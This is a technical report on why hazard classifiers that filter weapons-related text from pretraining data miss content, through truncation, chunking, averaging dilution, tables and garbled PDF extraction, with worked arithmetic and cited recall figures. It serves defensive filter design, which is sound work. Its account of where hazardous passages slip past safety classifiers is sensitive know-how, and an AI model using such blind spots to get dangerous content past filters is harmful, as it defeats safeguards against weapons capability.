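# Document length, chunking and format as causes of missed content in hazard filters for pretraining data

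## How text reaches a hazard filter and what a blind spot is

Pretraining data filtering removes unwanted text from a large language model's training data before training starts. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building such a model. The model learns to predict what comes next in hundreds of billions of words or more of text, mostly from the web, and learns facts in the process. A small share of those facts could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. To find the text that contains them, developers use a hazard classifier, usually a much smaller model, which scores text for how likely it is to teach a dangerous capability. They then remove text that scores too high.

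Hazard classifiers sometimes get a text's subject wrong. They also miss text whose subject they would otherwise recognize easily, because it is on page 55 of a long report, is in a table, or was garbled when extracted from a PDF. These misses have mechanical causes, so filter developers can look for them.

### Why developers filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) chose to filter the data because knowledge is hard to remove from a model once it has been learned. At Anthropic, they scored documents for information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a cutoff, and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant loss. Guessing gives 25%, so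 filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. That margin was only 8.7 points, however, so the model had little harmful knowledge to remove.

The argument is stronger for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered web text. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biology papers chosen to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. However, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost under $100 in computing for someone who already has suitable papers to train on.

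Developers still rely on filtering. Some have cited it to justify releasing weights openly, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's model card for an open-weight model, which describes filtering aimed especially at biosecurity hazards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filtering as one of the two parts of its developer's safety work and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers who mentioned filtering explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Most public knowledge of where filters fail therefore comes from open research projects.

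### The path of one document

Suppose a public agency posts an 80-page technical report on its website as a PDF. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, downloads the file. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that cuts off files above a size limit. The limit was 1 MiB until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since then.

Extraction software then turns the file into plain text. This is fairly easy for a web page, because tags mark the paragraphs and headings. A PDF, as Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes it, holds drawing commands, so the extractor has to work out the reading order from positions on the page. Pipelines usually clean the text and discard duplicates around this point. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) reduced 786 million web documents extracted from a crawl of German academic sites to 111 million distinct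 texts.

Next, the pipeline cuts documents that are too long for the classifier. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In English, a token averages roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. The hazard classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had a window of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words. When a document is longer than the window, the pipeline either splits it into chunks that fit or truncates it, which means scoring only part of it.

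The classifier gives each piece a score, typically between 0 and 1. When there are several chunks, an aggregation rule uses their scores and a threshold to reach one verdict. The threshold is the score above which the pipeline removes text. Thresholds do not carry over from one classifier to another. O'Brien and colleagues settled on 0.0105, while Chen and colleagues reported their main result at 0.939. To judge how strict either filter was, one also needs to know how its classifier's scores are distributed.

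Most filters keep or drop a document whole. If the filter keeps a document, the pipeline cuts it again into training sequences, which were 2,048 tokens long in *Deep Ignorance*. Nothing checks the text after this, and the language model trains on the 30,000th token of a report in the same way as on the first. *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to suppress knowledge during pretraining, notes that documents the classifier misses stay available for ordinary training.

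Two ratios describe how well the filter did:

- recall = hazardous items removed ÷ all hazardous items
- precision = hazardous items removed ÷ all items removed

Say a corpus contains 1,000 hazardous documents, and the filter removes 1,500 documents, of which 900 are hazardous. Recall is 90% and precision is 60%. Lowering the threshold can raise recall but never reduce it, and it usually lowers precision because the filter also removes more harmless text. Developers may be able to accept that. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post reports that a keyword filter removed about 10% of the training data with little harm to most benchmarks, and takes this as a sign that filtering too little is the more common problem.

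Recall is much harder to measure than precision, because someone has to search the text that the filter kept. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of 975 documents that a safety classifier had placed in its most severe class. A second round of annotation confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign, with safety data sheets and source code among the typical false alarms. Precision was poor, but the audit can't be used to estimate recall because it covered only documents that the classifier had already flagged.

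### What counts as a blind spot

A blind spot is a class of hazardous text that a filter systematically misses because of its length, position or format, not its topic. To check for one, a tester can give the classifier a set of hazardous passages (or harmless stand-ins) alone, as clean text, and then run them through the whole filter in their original setting, such as deep in a long document or inside a table. If recall is 95% for the passages alone and 40% in their original setting, the setting accounts for the 55-point drop. The 5% missed as clean text have some other cause.

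Part of that 5% will be random error, meaning misses with no length, place or format in common. A lower threshold or a second classifier will catch some of these. An average can hide a blind spot, however. Suppose the classifier stops reading before it reaches 100 of 1,000 hazardous passages, and catches 95% of the other 900. Its overall recall is 85.5%, which looks like a slightly worse classifier, but its recall on the 100 late passages is zero at every threshold. Those passages come from long documents such as manuals, theses and technical reports rather than from a random sample of the corpus, so a model could learn a good deal about whatever such documents tend to cover.

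Disagreement over what is hazardous is a separate problem. A passage missed because of the definition scores low even when the classifier reads it alone, so moving it to page one or retyping it would not help. Much of biology and chemistry is dual-use (the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons), and O'Brien and colleagues note that attempts to draw a precise line usually leave grey areas. They avoided the problem by adopting an existing benchmark as their target. Chen and colleagues instead prompted a large model with a written definition of harm. It scored best of their classifiers on synthetic test documents, with an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96, but when they added it as a second stage to their filter, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more harmful knowledge. They suspect that real documents differ from the synthetic ones and that the definition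 of harm is too nuanced for a simple prompt.

Blind spots come from ordinary habits of layout, not from anyone altering text to get it past a filter. Scientists put measurements in tables and methods in supplements because their readers expect to find them there. Blind spots are easier to study than deliberate evasion because layouts do not change in response to a filter. A miss rate estimated from a random sample of the corpus should therefore hold for the rest of it, but that inference fails against an adversary who adapts.

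### Scored text and training text

A pipeline often holds more than one version of a document. The scored text is the version the classifier reads, and the training text is the version the language model trains on. Builders tend to assume the two are the same.

Text missing from both the scored and training versions of a document does no harm, because the model never trains on it. Text that appears only in the scored version can cause a needless removal if the classifier flags it. Hazardous text that appears only in the training version is the dangerous case, because no threshold will catch it unless something else in the same document triggers removal.

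*Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) studied 7.9 million PDFs for which both the truncated files in Common Crawl and complete copies exist. The 1 MiB limit had truncated 23% of the documents, and those documents held 63% of the text. Two common extractors could recover so little from the truncated files that, by Foppiano's estimate, 55–62% of the corpus's text was out of reach. This is a large loss of training data but not a blind spot, because any hazards in the missing text never reached the model. It would become a blind spot if a developer scored the truncated files and later trained on complete copies. Hugging Face fetched 137 million complete copies before extracting any text, so a filter would score the same version that the model trains on.

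The simplest blind spot occurs when a pipeline removes a table before scoring a document but keeps it for training. Some pipelines already remove tables for a harmless purpose, which is to identify a document's language. Hugging Face took tables out temporarily for this step because its language identifier struggled on pages that contained them. Idahl and colleagues also dropped table rows, and everything after the first 40,000 characters, before identifying the language. This is reasonable because a few paragraphs are enough to tell German from English. But a hazard classifier that received the same stripped copy could not detect a hazardous table, and the language model would still train on it. A builder who reuses a cleaned copy from an earlier step could create this blind spot without noticing.

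A garbled paragraph may or may not be a blind spot. Suppose the extractor has put spaces inside words or run two columns together, and both the classifier and the language model receive the damaged text. If it is unreadable, neither model gets anything from it and no harm follows. If it is half readable, the classifier may give it a low score while the language model still learns something from it. The miss is then a blind spot caused by format, even though the scored text and the training text are identical. Comparing the two texts will not reveal it, nor will it reveal dilution, in which benign text around a hazardous passage lowers the score. The problem can also arise later, if a developer re-extracts the PDF with better software but keeps the old scores. A clean paragraph then goes into training based on the garbled version's score.

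### The sample report

One invented document is enough to work through the arithmetic of most blind spots. This sample report is 40,000 tokens long (about 30,000 words, or 80 pages) and harmless except for one hazardous passage of 600 tokens, roughly a page, at tokens 27,001 to 27,600. The passage stands for any text that the classifier would flag if it read that text alone.

The passage makes up 1.5% of the report and begins about two thirds of the way through. A classifier with a window of 8,192 tokens needs five chunks to cover the whole report. If a hazard classifier had the 40,000-character limit that Idahl and colleagues set for language identification, it would stop after about 10,000 tokens, roughly 17,000 tokens before the passage begins. The training run has no such limit. If the report is split from the beginning into sequences of 2,048 tokens, it fills nineteen sequences and part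 of a twentieth, and the whole passage falls inside the fourteenth.

Even one hazardous page in eighty may matter. The experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which used medical knowledge as a harmless proxy, suggest that models can learn capabilities effectively from short stretches within documents. Dropping the whole report is safe but wasteful, because it discards 39,400 harmless tokens along with the 600 hazardous ones.

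### How common long documents are

The sample report would be unusual on the open web. The main pretraining corpus in *Deep Ignorance* has about 500 billion tokens in 409,935,485 documents, an average of about 1,220 tokens per document, which is less than a sixth of the classifier's window. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a census of markup in pretraining corpora, describes one web corpus with documents of 244 tokens and gives a median of 77,297 tokens for books. Official documents fall in between. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), a collection of legal and government texts, has a median of 1,855 tokens, but nearly one document in 40 has 32,000 or more.

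| Corpus | Median tokens | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web text, O'Brien and colleagues | not given | about 1,220 |
| German academic web pages, Idahl and colleagues | 337 | about 2,060 |
| German academic PDFs, Idahl and colleagues | 1,292 | about 8,000 |
| Legal and government texts, *The KL3M Data Project* | 1,855 | 6,237 |
| Web PDFs, Hugging Face | about 1,300 (5,300 characters) | about 6,300 |
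| Books, *The Announcement Carries the Cue* | 77,297 | not given |

Wherever both figures are available, the mean document length is several times the median. Most documents are short, and a few very long ones hold much of the text. In the PDFs that Foppiano studied, documents of more than 50 pages were 5% of the files and 53.5% of the text. A filter that worked perfectly on documents of up to 50 pages and missed everything in longer ones would cover 95% of those files but less than half of their text. Idahl and colleagues found that a quarter of their tokens were in documents of at least 131,072 tokens, more than three times the length of the sample report.

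These figures describe text in general, and hazardous passages may be distributed differently across document lengths. There is some reason to expect technical material to be in longer documents. Among the German-language web pages in *RefinedGAW*, academic research accounts for 60% of documents but 83% of tokens.

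## Truncated text that the classifier never reads

When a filter truncates the sample report to its first 8,192 tokens, the classifier stops almost 19,000 tokens before the hazardous passage begins, so the report gets the same score with or without the passage.

### Why classifiers read only part of a document

Most recent text classifiers are transformers, like large language models. A standard transformer computes a weight for every pair of tokens in its input, so a text of n tokens needs n² weights. That is about 262,000 for 512 tokens and 67 million for 8,192, so 16 times the text needs 256 times as many weights. Other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to length, so running time rises less steeply than the number of weights. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (Khan and T, 2026) reports running times for a small classifier on batches of eight texts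 that filled its window. A batch took 206 milliseconds at 512 tokens and 2,971 at 4,096, about 14 times as long for eight times the text.

BERT, the 2018 model on which many text classifiers are based, can process at most 512 tokens at once. Longformer raised this limit to 4,096 in 2020 by having most tokens attend only to nearby tokens. The hazard classifier in *Deep Ignorance* is based on ModernBERT, a 2024 model that can process 8,192.

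Developers often set a shorter window than the model allows. Khan and T's classifier stops at 512 tokens, although its underlying network was trained on sequences of 8,192. *qrater-web-base-v1.0* (2026), a classifier of web page quality, truncates pages at 4,096 tokens, although its underlying model supports 32,000. Instructions also take up part of the window. In Khan and T's classifier, the question and possible answers leave 444 to 485 of the 512 tokens for the document. A long definition of hazard in the prompt likewise leaves less room for the document.

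Splitting a document into chunks avoids the n² growth, because compute then rises in proportion to length, but reading a long document to the end still takes more compute than truncating it. The German academic PDFs that Idahl and colleagues collected average about 8,000 tokens, so a classifier with a 512-token window would process at least 15 times as much text if it read them to the end as it would if it read only the first window. Labelling a web corpus takes a lot of compute even with truncation. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 24 trillion tokens with labels for topic, page type and quality, took about 90,000 GPU-hours to label, after its developers had shortened the longest documents to save time.

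### Which part to read

According to *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026), the most common way to handle long documents is to keep only the first 512 tokens, which often does little damage because many kinds of document put the most important information first. A pipeline can instead read only the end, or both the beginning and the end, which helps with documents that end with a summary.

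A pipeline can also sample the document, either by taking one continuous block from a random position or by picking many random sentences. Picking random sentences makes the classifier more likely to read some of a short passage, but it will read very little of it. Suppose the sample report has 1,600 sentences of 25 tokens each, 24 of them in the hazardous passage. Twenty random sentences include at least one of those 24 about 26% of the time, while a random block of 512 tokens overlaps the passage about 3% of the time. However, one sentence out of the 24 may look harmless by itself.

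*Improving the Efficiency of Long Document Classification using Sentence Ranking Approach* (2025) selects key sentences, meaning those with many terms typical of a subject, on the reasoning that a few of these are enough to classify an article as sport or politics. Some other ranking methods, such as TextRank, rank sentences higher if they resemble many others in the same document. For hazards this could be worse than choosing at random, since one hazardous page among eighty harmless ones is unlikely to resemble the rest. A selector trained to find hazardous sentences would avoid this problem, but it would have to read every sentence first, which would make it a hazard classifier without truncation.

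### The chance of catching a passage

Suppose a passage of m tokens is equally likely to begin anywhere in a document of N tokens. It has N − m + 1 possible starting positions. If the classifier reads one continuous window of w tokens, the passage fits wholly inside it from w − m + 1 of them. The chance of reading the whole passage is therefore:

P = (w − m + 1) / (N − m + 1)

This holds when w is at least m and no larger than N. If the passage is longer than the window, the chance is zero.

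In the sample report, N is 40,000 and m is 600, so the passage can start at 39,401 positions. A window on the first 8,192 tokens holds the whole passage for 7,593 of them, or 19.3%. Separate windows on the first and last 2,048 tokens hold it for 1,449 positions each, or 7.4% in total. A 512-token window is too short to hold the whole passage.

These figures are upper limits on the filter's recall. If the classifier catches 95% of the passages it reads in full, recall on reports like this one is about 18% for the 8,192-token window. Recall can be higher only if part of a passage, or something else in the opening pages, also triggers removal.

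Technical detail tends to come later in a document than the formula assumes with its random starting positions, because many journals print the methods after the discussion and appendices almost always come last. If hazardous passages always fell in the second half of a 40,000-token document, the first 8,192 tokens would catch none of them, and the last 8,192 would catch 39.1%. The first and last 2,048 together would catch 7.5%, nearly the same as with random positions.

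Reading the end of a document is less useful than you would expect from those numbers, because many papers finish with a reference list, and fifty references can fill 2,048 tokens. Filter builders can measure where flagged passages begin, rather than assume it, by scoring a sample of long documents in full. They can then calculate the share of those passages that each window would have caught.

### What current corpora do

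Hugging Face's classifiers for FinePDFs score the first 2,048 tokens of each document. If the document has more than 10,000 characters, they also score the last 2,048 tokens, and the higher score counts. The classifiers are built on ModernBERT, which supports a window four times as long.

The rule was used to judge quality, not hazard. The scores measured educational value, similarity to questions and answers, and how cleanly the text had been extracted from the PDF, and one of them was also used to remove spam. The rule is sensible for that purpose, and the median document, at about 5,300 characters, is read in full. A little text goes unread in documents just under the limit. A document of 9,900 characters has roughly 2,475 tokens, and the classifier doesn't read the last 400 or so. It misses more in text with fewer characters per token, such as columns of numbers.

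In the sample report, the two windows cover tokens 1 to 2,048 and 37,953 to 40,000. The hazardous passage lies between them, more than 10,000 tokens from the nearer one. Taking the higher of the two scores is cautious, since a hazardous page at either end would remove the document, but pages outside the windows don't affect either score.

Hugging Face used a classifier to select web pages for FineWeb-Edu by educational value. In the discussion *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*, a user, divonysus, asked how the selection had dealt with long pages, and a member of the Hugging Face team replied that the code truncates them to the classifier's context length. The classifier belongs to a model family for which Snowflake lists a regular context of 512 tokens. The example code for NVIDIA's *nemocurator-fineweb-mixtral-edu-classifier*, which does a similar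 job, also stops at 512 tokens.

Essential AI reads documents of up to 30,000 characters in full. From longer ones it takes the first 10,000 characters, a random 10,000 from the middle and the last 10,000, or about 7,500 tokens in total. This improves on a fixed window because almost every position has some chance of being read. However, the random piece has only about a 6% chance of containing the whole hazardous passage in the sample report. Drawing twelve random pieces would raise the chance to just over half, but it would mean reading 30,000 tokens, when the full report is only 40,000.

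*Essential-Web v1.0* trained a small classifier to imitate a large model's labels, and both models read the same shortened texts. This keeps training consistent with use, but measuring how closely the two models agree cannot reveal content that both missed. Anyone who used the published topic labels to screen out a hazardous field could miss the same content.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open language model, describes different methods for web pages and PDFs. The developers sorted web pages by topic and quality with fastText, a simple classifier that averages the vectors of words and short phrases and has no context window. For scientific PDFs, which average about 9,600 tokens, they also ran a personal-data filter in which one model checked the first page for sensitive details and another identified the type of document from its first 5,000 characters. This works well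 for a bank statement, which is recognizable from the top of page one, but a thesis with patient records in an appendix could pass the filter.

O'Brien and colleagues scored every chunk of each document instead of truncating, because many of their documents were longer than ModernBERT's context window. They flagged a document if any chunk's score exceeded the threshold.

| Text that gets a score | Where | Chance of including the whole 600-token passage at a random position in 40,000 tokens |
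|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens | FineWeb-Edu | 0% |
| First 5,000 characters | PDF document types, *Olmo 3* | 1.7% |
| First and last 2,048 tokens | FinePDFs, Hugging Face | 7.4% |
| First 4,096 tokens | *qrater-web-base-v1.0* | 8.9% |
| Beginning, random middle piece and end | *Essential-Web v1.0* | 14.5% |
| Every chunk | O'Brien and colleagues | 100%, except where a chunk boundary splits the passage |

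Only the last of these rules comes from a hazard filter. Developers wrote the others to learn something else about each document, so the low percentages are not a criticism of them.

### The case for truncation and the case against

Ordering the results by document length removes most of the apparent disagreement between two 2022 papers about whether truncation matters. *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (Park, Vyas and Shah, 2022) found that BERT on the first 512 tokens, still the usual window at the time, often matched or beat models that read more. *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (Dai, Darkner and colleagues, 2022) found large gains from reading further.

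| Documents | Tested by | Mean tokens | First 512 tokens | Longformer, up to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Park and colleagues | 369 | 84.8 | 83.4 |
| Newsgroup posts | Dai and colleagues | 551 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| Book summaries | Park and colleagues | 574 | 58.2 | 56.5 |
| EU laws | Park and colleagues | 708 | 73.1 | 54.5 |
| EU laws, key sections moved to the end | Park and colleagues | 708 | 70.5 | 56.5 |
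| Pairs of book summaries | Park and colleagues | 1,149 | 52.2 | 57.8 |
| Human rights cases (ECtHR) | Dai and colleagues | 2,532 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Hospital discharge summaries (MIMIC-III) | Dai and colleagues | 2,737 | 56.1 | 68.2 |

The newsgroup scores are accuracy, and the others are F1. Both papers also used a set of partisan news articles, but Dai and colleagues warn against drawing practical conclusions from it because its test set has only 65 articles.

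Part of the case for truncation was that it saves computing time. In Park and colleagues' tests, Longformer took about 12 times as long to run as BERT. CogLTX, which trains one model to pick key sentences for another, took 12.5 times as long to run and over 100 times as long to train. Neither was reliably more accurate than BERT. Moving the most informative sections of EU laws to the end was meant to lower the accuracy of a model that reads only the beginning, but BERT lost just 2.6 points. This was a mild test because the documents average 708 tokens, and BERT's 512 still cover most of that.

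Truncation did worst on the paired book summaries, where a correct answer needs information from both halves. Adding random sentences to the first 512 tokens recovered 4.3 of the lost points. Random sentences also worked slightly better than sentences selected by TextRank on four of the six sets, which gives little support for key-sentence selection.

Hospital discharge summaries are the closest of these to the hazard problem. Each has about six of 50 possible codes for diagnoses and procedures, and a single remark can justify a code. The best of Dai and colleagues' own models read 8,192 tokens and scored 71.1, 15 points above the truncated baseline. Some of that gain came from the model being larger and specialized in medicine. A smaller one with the same window scored 70.1, and although up to two of those points were probably due to an added component that lets the model use different parts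 of the text for each code, most of the gain remains.

The human rights cases show that which tokens a classifier reads can matter nearly as much as how many. The classifier scored 79.0 with 512 random tokens, 73.5 with the first 512, and 72.4 with the 512 that a word-frequency measure picked as most informative. But on the hospital summaries, random tokens gave worse results than the first 512, so a builder can't know which way of selecting tokens suits a corpus without testing it there.

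### Labels for documents and labels for passages

Truncation works when the label describes the whole document. If a document is cut into K stretches, each as long as the classifier's window, and r of them contain enough evidence for the label, a random stretch supports the right label with probability r/K. A chemistry textbook is about chemistry on nearly every page, so r is close to K and almost any stretch will do. The sample report has one hazardous passage, so r is 1, and the probability is about 1 in 5 with a window of 8,192 tokens and about 1 in 78 with a window of 512, even if we assume that a fragment of the passage is enough evidence.

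A classifier that reads only the opening of a document may find enough there to justify removing it, but it can't establish that the later pages are harmless. A truncating filter will therefore tend to catch documents *about* a dangerous subject, because the subject appears in their titles and abstracts. It will tend to miss documents on broader subjects that include some hazardous material later on, such as a general laboratory manual with one hazardous protocol in an appendix.

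Recent results on longer windows mostly fit this account. *Beyond Token Limits* (2025) tested Longformer on labels for policy topics and found no significant difference between cutoffs of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. About 83% of the texts had fewer than 2,048 tokens, so truncation could remove much text from only a few, but the paper also suggests that the first 512 tokens often reveal the topic. *Polish ModernBERT* (Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues, 2026) compared otherwise matching models with windows of 512 and 8,192 tokens. The longer window added 5.56 points for the smaller model and 4.91 for the larger on tasks chosen or built to require long documents, such as checking claims against distant parts of a plot summary. On other datasets with long inputs, it added only 0.86 and 0.82 points.

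Passage-like labels can gain more from a longer window. In *Semantic Preprocessing for LLM-based Malware Analysis* (2025), doubling the window to 1,024 tokens raised the F1 for one class of malicious program from 0.43 to 0.75. The researchers also switched from BERT to ModernBERT at the same time, so the longer window may not account for the whole increase.

In the closest published test on a safety filter for pretraining data, reading more of each page helped slightly. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for web pages with hate, sexual content, self-harm and similar material. Increasing the filter's input from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised recall from 0.79 to 0.81 and precision from 0.86 to 0.88. Hazard filters could gain more from reading further, because a pornographic page is usually pornographic throughout, and 1,024 tokens is still less than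 the average web document in *Deep Ignorance*.

### What a longer window does not fix

A longer window moves the cutoff further into the document, but a filter with an 8,192-token window still misses four fifths of the sample report. A model with a short window can read more of a document than one with a long window if it reads the text in chunks. *Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification* (2025) compared classifiers on complete papers about invasive species. The 512-token model read each paper to the end in overlapping chunks, while ModernBERT read only the first 8,192 tokens. *EpiLens* (2026), a system for finding epidemiological knowledge in papers, also uses ModernBERT, but with several windows when a paper is too long for one.

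Khan and T placed short texts with known answers, on matters such as urgency or the cause of a hardware failure, at chosen positions in long synthetic documents. When the decisive text lay beyond the cutoff, their classifier answered 26.4% of questions correctly, against 27.0% for guessing. Its average confidence was 0.57, the same as when it had read the text, so the confidence scores gave no usable sign of which answers lacked their evidence. The software logs a warning when it truncates a document, but the warning also appears when the decisive text was within range.

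Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem, because none of Khan and T's 1,221 existing test examples was long enough to be truncated. They had to build long documents to test for it. Similarly, a hazard classifier tested on short excerpts can score very well and still miss the same text when it appears on page 55 of a document.

Raising the window from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved accuracy in position tests by only 6.2 points for the classifier as released, and by 21.6 points for a version trained further on long documents. Even when all the text was inside the window, the released version's accuracy fell from 60% when the decisive text came first to 38% when 100 tokens of irrelevant text preceded it.

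## Text that the classifier reads but underweights

A hazardous passage inside the classifier's window can still have little effect on the score. Two effects could explain why Khan and T's classifier lost accuracy even on text inside its window. Dilution lowers the score as more benign text surrounds the passage. A position effect changes the score when the passage moves within a text of the same length. Long documents tend to produce both, since the passage is a smaller share of the text and is usually further from the beginning.

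### From thousands of tokens to one score

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. A classifier then has to combine thousands of these vectors into one score. Many classifiers use mean pooling, which averages the vectors, and then compute the score from the average.

In the sample report, the fourth chunk of 8,192 tokens contains the whole hazardous passage. The passage fills 600 of those tokens, or 7.3%. Suppose that hazardous tokens contribute +4 on average to a raw score, that benign tokens contribute −4, and that the classifier simply averages these contributions. The chunk's raw score is then:

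0.073 × 4 + 0.927 × (−4) = −3.41

The usual formula for turning a raw score x into a value between 0 and 1 is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). It gives 0.98 for the passage alone and 0.03 for the chunk.

| Tokens scored together | Passage's share | Raw score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (the passage alone) | 100% | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| 2,048 | 29.3% | −1.66 | 0.16 |
| 8,192 | 7.3% | −3.41 | 0.032 |
| 40,000 (the whole report) | 1.5% | −3.88 | 0.020 |
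| Any number, all benign | 0% | −4.00 | 0.018 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the passage would have to fill half the chunk to trigger removal. A threshold of 0.025 would catch it when it fills 7.3% of the chunk, but only if all benign chunks scored close to 0.018. Benign scores vary by subject. The passage raises the chunk's raw score by 0.59, and the difference in raw score between a harmless cookery page and a harmless microbiology page could easily be larger. Lowering the threshold would then remove a lot of harmless microbiology before it caught the diluted passage.

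Real classifiers can do better than the one in this example because token vectors already reflect the surrounding text, and training can give hazardous tokens much more influence. If those tokens contributed +51 instead of +4, the chunk would score about 0.5. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) argues that modern encoders, the models that turn text into vectors, lose only limited information by averaging.

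Averaging sentence vectors loses more information when the text is more varied. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) proves this for vectors of equal length. If k sentences have an average distance D from one another, their average distance from the pooled vector is 1 − √(1 − D(k − 1)/k). For ten sentences, the distance from the pooled vector is 0.05 when D is 0.1 and 0.26 when D is 0.5. An average therefore represents a text on one subject quite well, but it represents one hazardous page in a harmless report poorly, because that page differs from nearly everything else in the average.

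Other classifiers use the vector of a single special token, which collects information from the rest of the text through attention. Attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on one token means less for the others. If each hazardous token gets ten times the weight of a benign one, the 600-token passage gets 6,000 / (6,000 + 7,592), or 44%, of the attention in the 8,192-token chunk. If the classifier read the whole report at once, the passage would get 13%. Both shares are far larger than under plain averaging, but the passage's share still falls as the benign text grows.

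*LMK > CLS* (2026) argues that in long texts, averaging token vectors dilutes local detail and relying on a single token creates a bottleneck. Its method adds several "landmark" tokens to the text and averages only their vectors, which substantially improved searches of long documents. That average would still combine a short passage with the rest of the document.

The weight a classifier gives to a short passage depends on the examples it was trained on. If nearly every hazardous example is hazardous throughout, a classifier can do well in training by flagging only text that is mostly hazardous. It will also do well in testing if the test examples are similar. According to *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), developers train and test guardrails, the classifiers that check a chatbot's prompts and responses, almost exclusively on short text.

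### How much recall falls

Chen, Wu and Hu's experiments give the clearest measurements of dilution so far. They took harmful and harmless texts from 17 safety benchmarks and inserted them into harmless Wikipedia text to make documents of 256 to 32,768 words. They then ran 15 guardrails on these documents (13 models, two of them at both strict and loose settings). Average recall fell from 76.0% at the shortest length to 25.1% at the longest.

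To check whether length alone caused that drop, they also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text, so that nothing diluted it. Recall fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Length alone therefore lowered recall by about 18 points, compared with 51 when the harmful share also shrank. Some of the 18 points may come from inputs that exceeded a model's context window.

The models differed enormously:

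| Guardrail | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

At 256 words, WildGuard had slightly better recall than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, but it finds almost nothing in a long report. A builder who compared the two only on short examples could choose WildGuard.

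Chen, Wu and Hu also grouped results by the harmful text's share of the input. For prompts, recall fell from 73.7% when the share was at least 50% to 31.7% when it was below 0.5%. For responses, it fell from 83.5% to 33.6%. These figures slightly overstate the effect of dilution, because such small shares occur only in long inputs.

Measurements inside six of the models support the attention explanation. As inputs grew 128-fold, attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five, and the models' preference for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank with it. On the same long inputs, hiding everything except the harmful text raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. The models still flagged 24.0% of inputs when they could see only an equal amount of harmless text, so some of their correct verdicts on full inputs may not have depended on the harmful text.

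A lower threshold for flagging longer texts might recover part of the loss. As LlamaGuard3's recall fell from 66.1% to 14.5%, the share of harmless inputs that it passed rose from 92.1% to 98.3%, so it was labeling more inputs of both kinds safe. Lowering the threshold could not help where harmful and harmless inputs get the same scores.

The harmful texts were chatbot prompts and responses. Chen, Wu and Hu surrounded them with random filler in half of the inputs and with filler that resembled the harmful text in the other half. Average recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with the similar filler. A hazardous passage in a technical report usually has related text around it, so the random filler probably exaggerated the problem slightly. Recall also fell by 33 to 41 points when the filler was Chinese text, source code or real conversations, so the result doesn't depend on Wikipedia filler.

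### Finding every harmful sentence

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *On the Sensitivity of Instruction-tuned LLMs to Harmful Sentences in Long Inputs*, set a harder task in which language models received a numbered list of sentences and had to give the numbers of the harmful ones. They tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The sentences averaged about 30 tokens and came from three datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, mostly from social media.

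Prompts were 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens long, and harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the text. Each combination was tested 128 times with different random sentences. Additional tests of Qwen and Mistral used prompts of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens.

Recall fell as prompts grew longer and rose with the harmful share. To isolate dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser held the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Both recall and precision fell. Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to harmful and harmless sentences, peaked when about a quarter of the text was harmful. At 50%, recall was still rising, but the models made more mistakes on the harmless sentences.

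For comparison, the models also judged sentences one at a time:

| Recall on single sentences | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89.1% | 70.5% | 90.0% |
| Offensive language | 89.4% | 77.3% | 84.5% |
| Toxic comments | 98.4% | 94.5% | 97.5% |

Recall in long prompts stayed below the single-sentence level, partly because the models flagged fewer sentences. When Llama 3 read the sentences in the hate speech dataset one at a time, it flagged 71% of them, although only 38% were hateful. Flagging 71% at random would give a recall of 71%. In long prompts, the models flagged roughly the right number of sentences but often the wrong ones. Precision in the shorter prompts was sometimes better than for single sentences.

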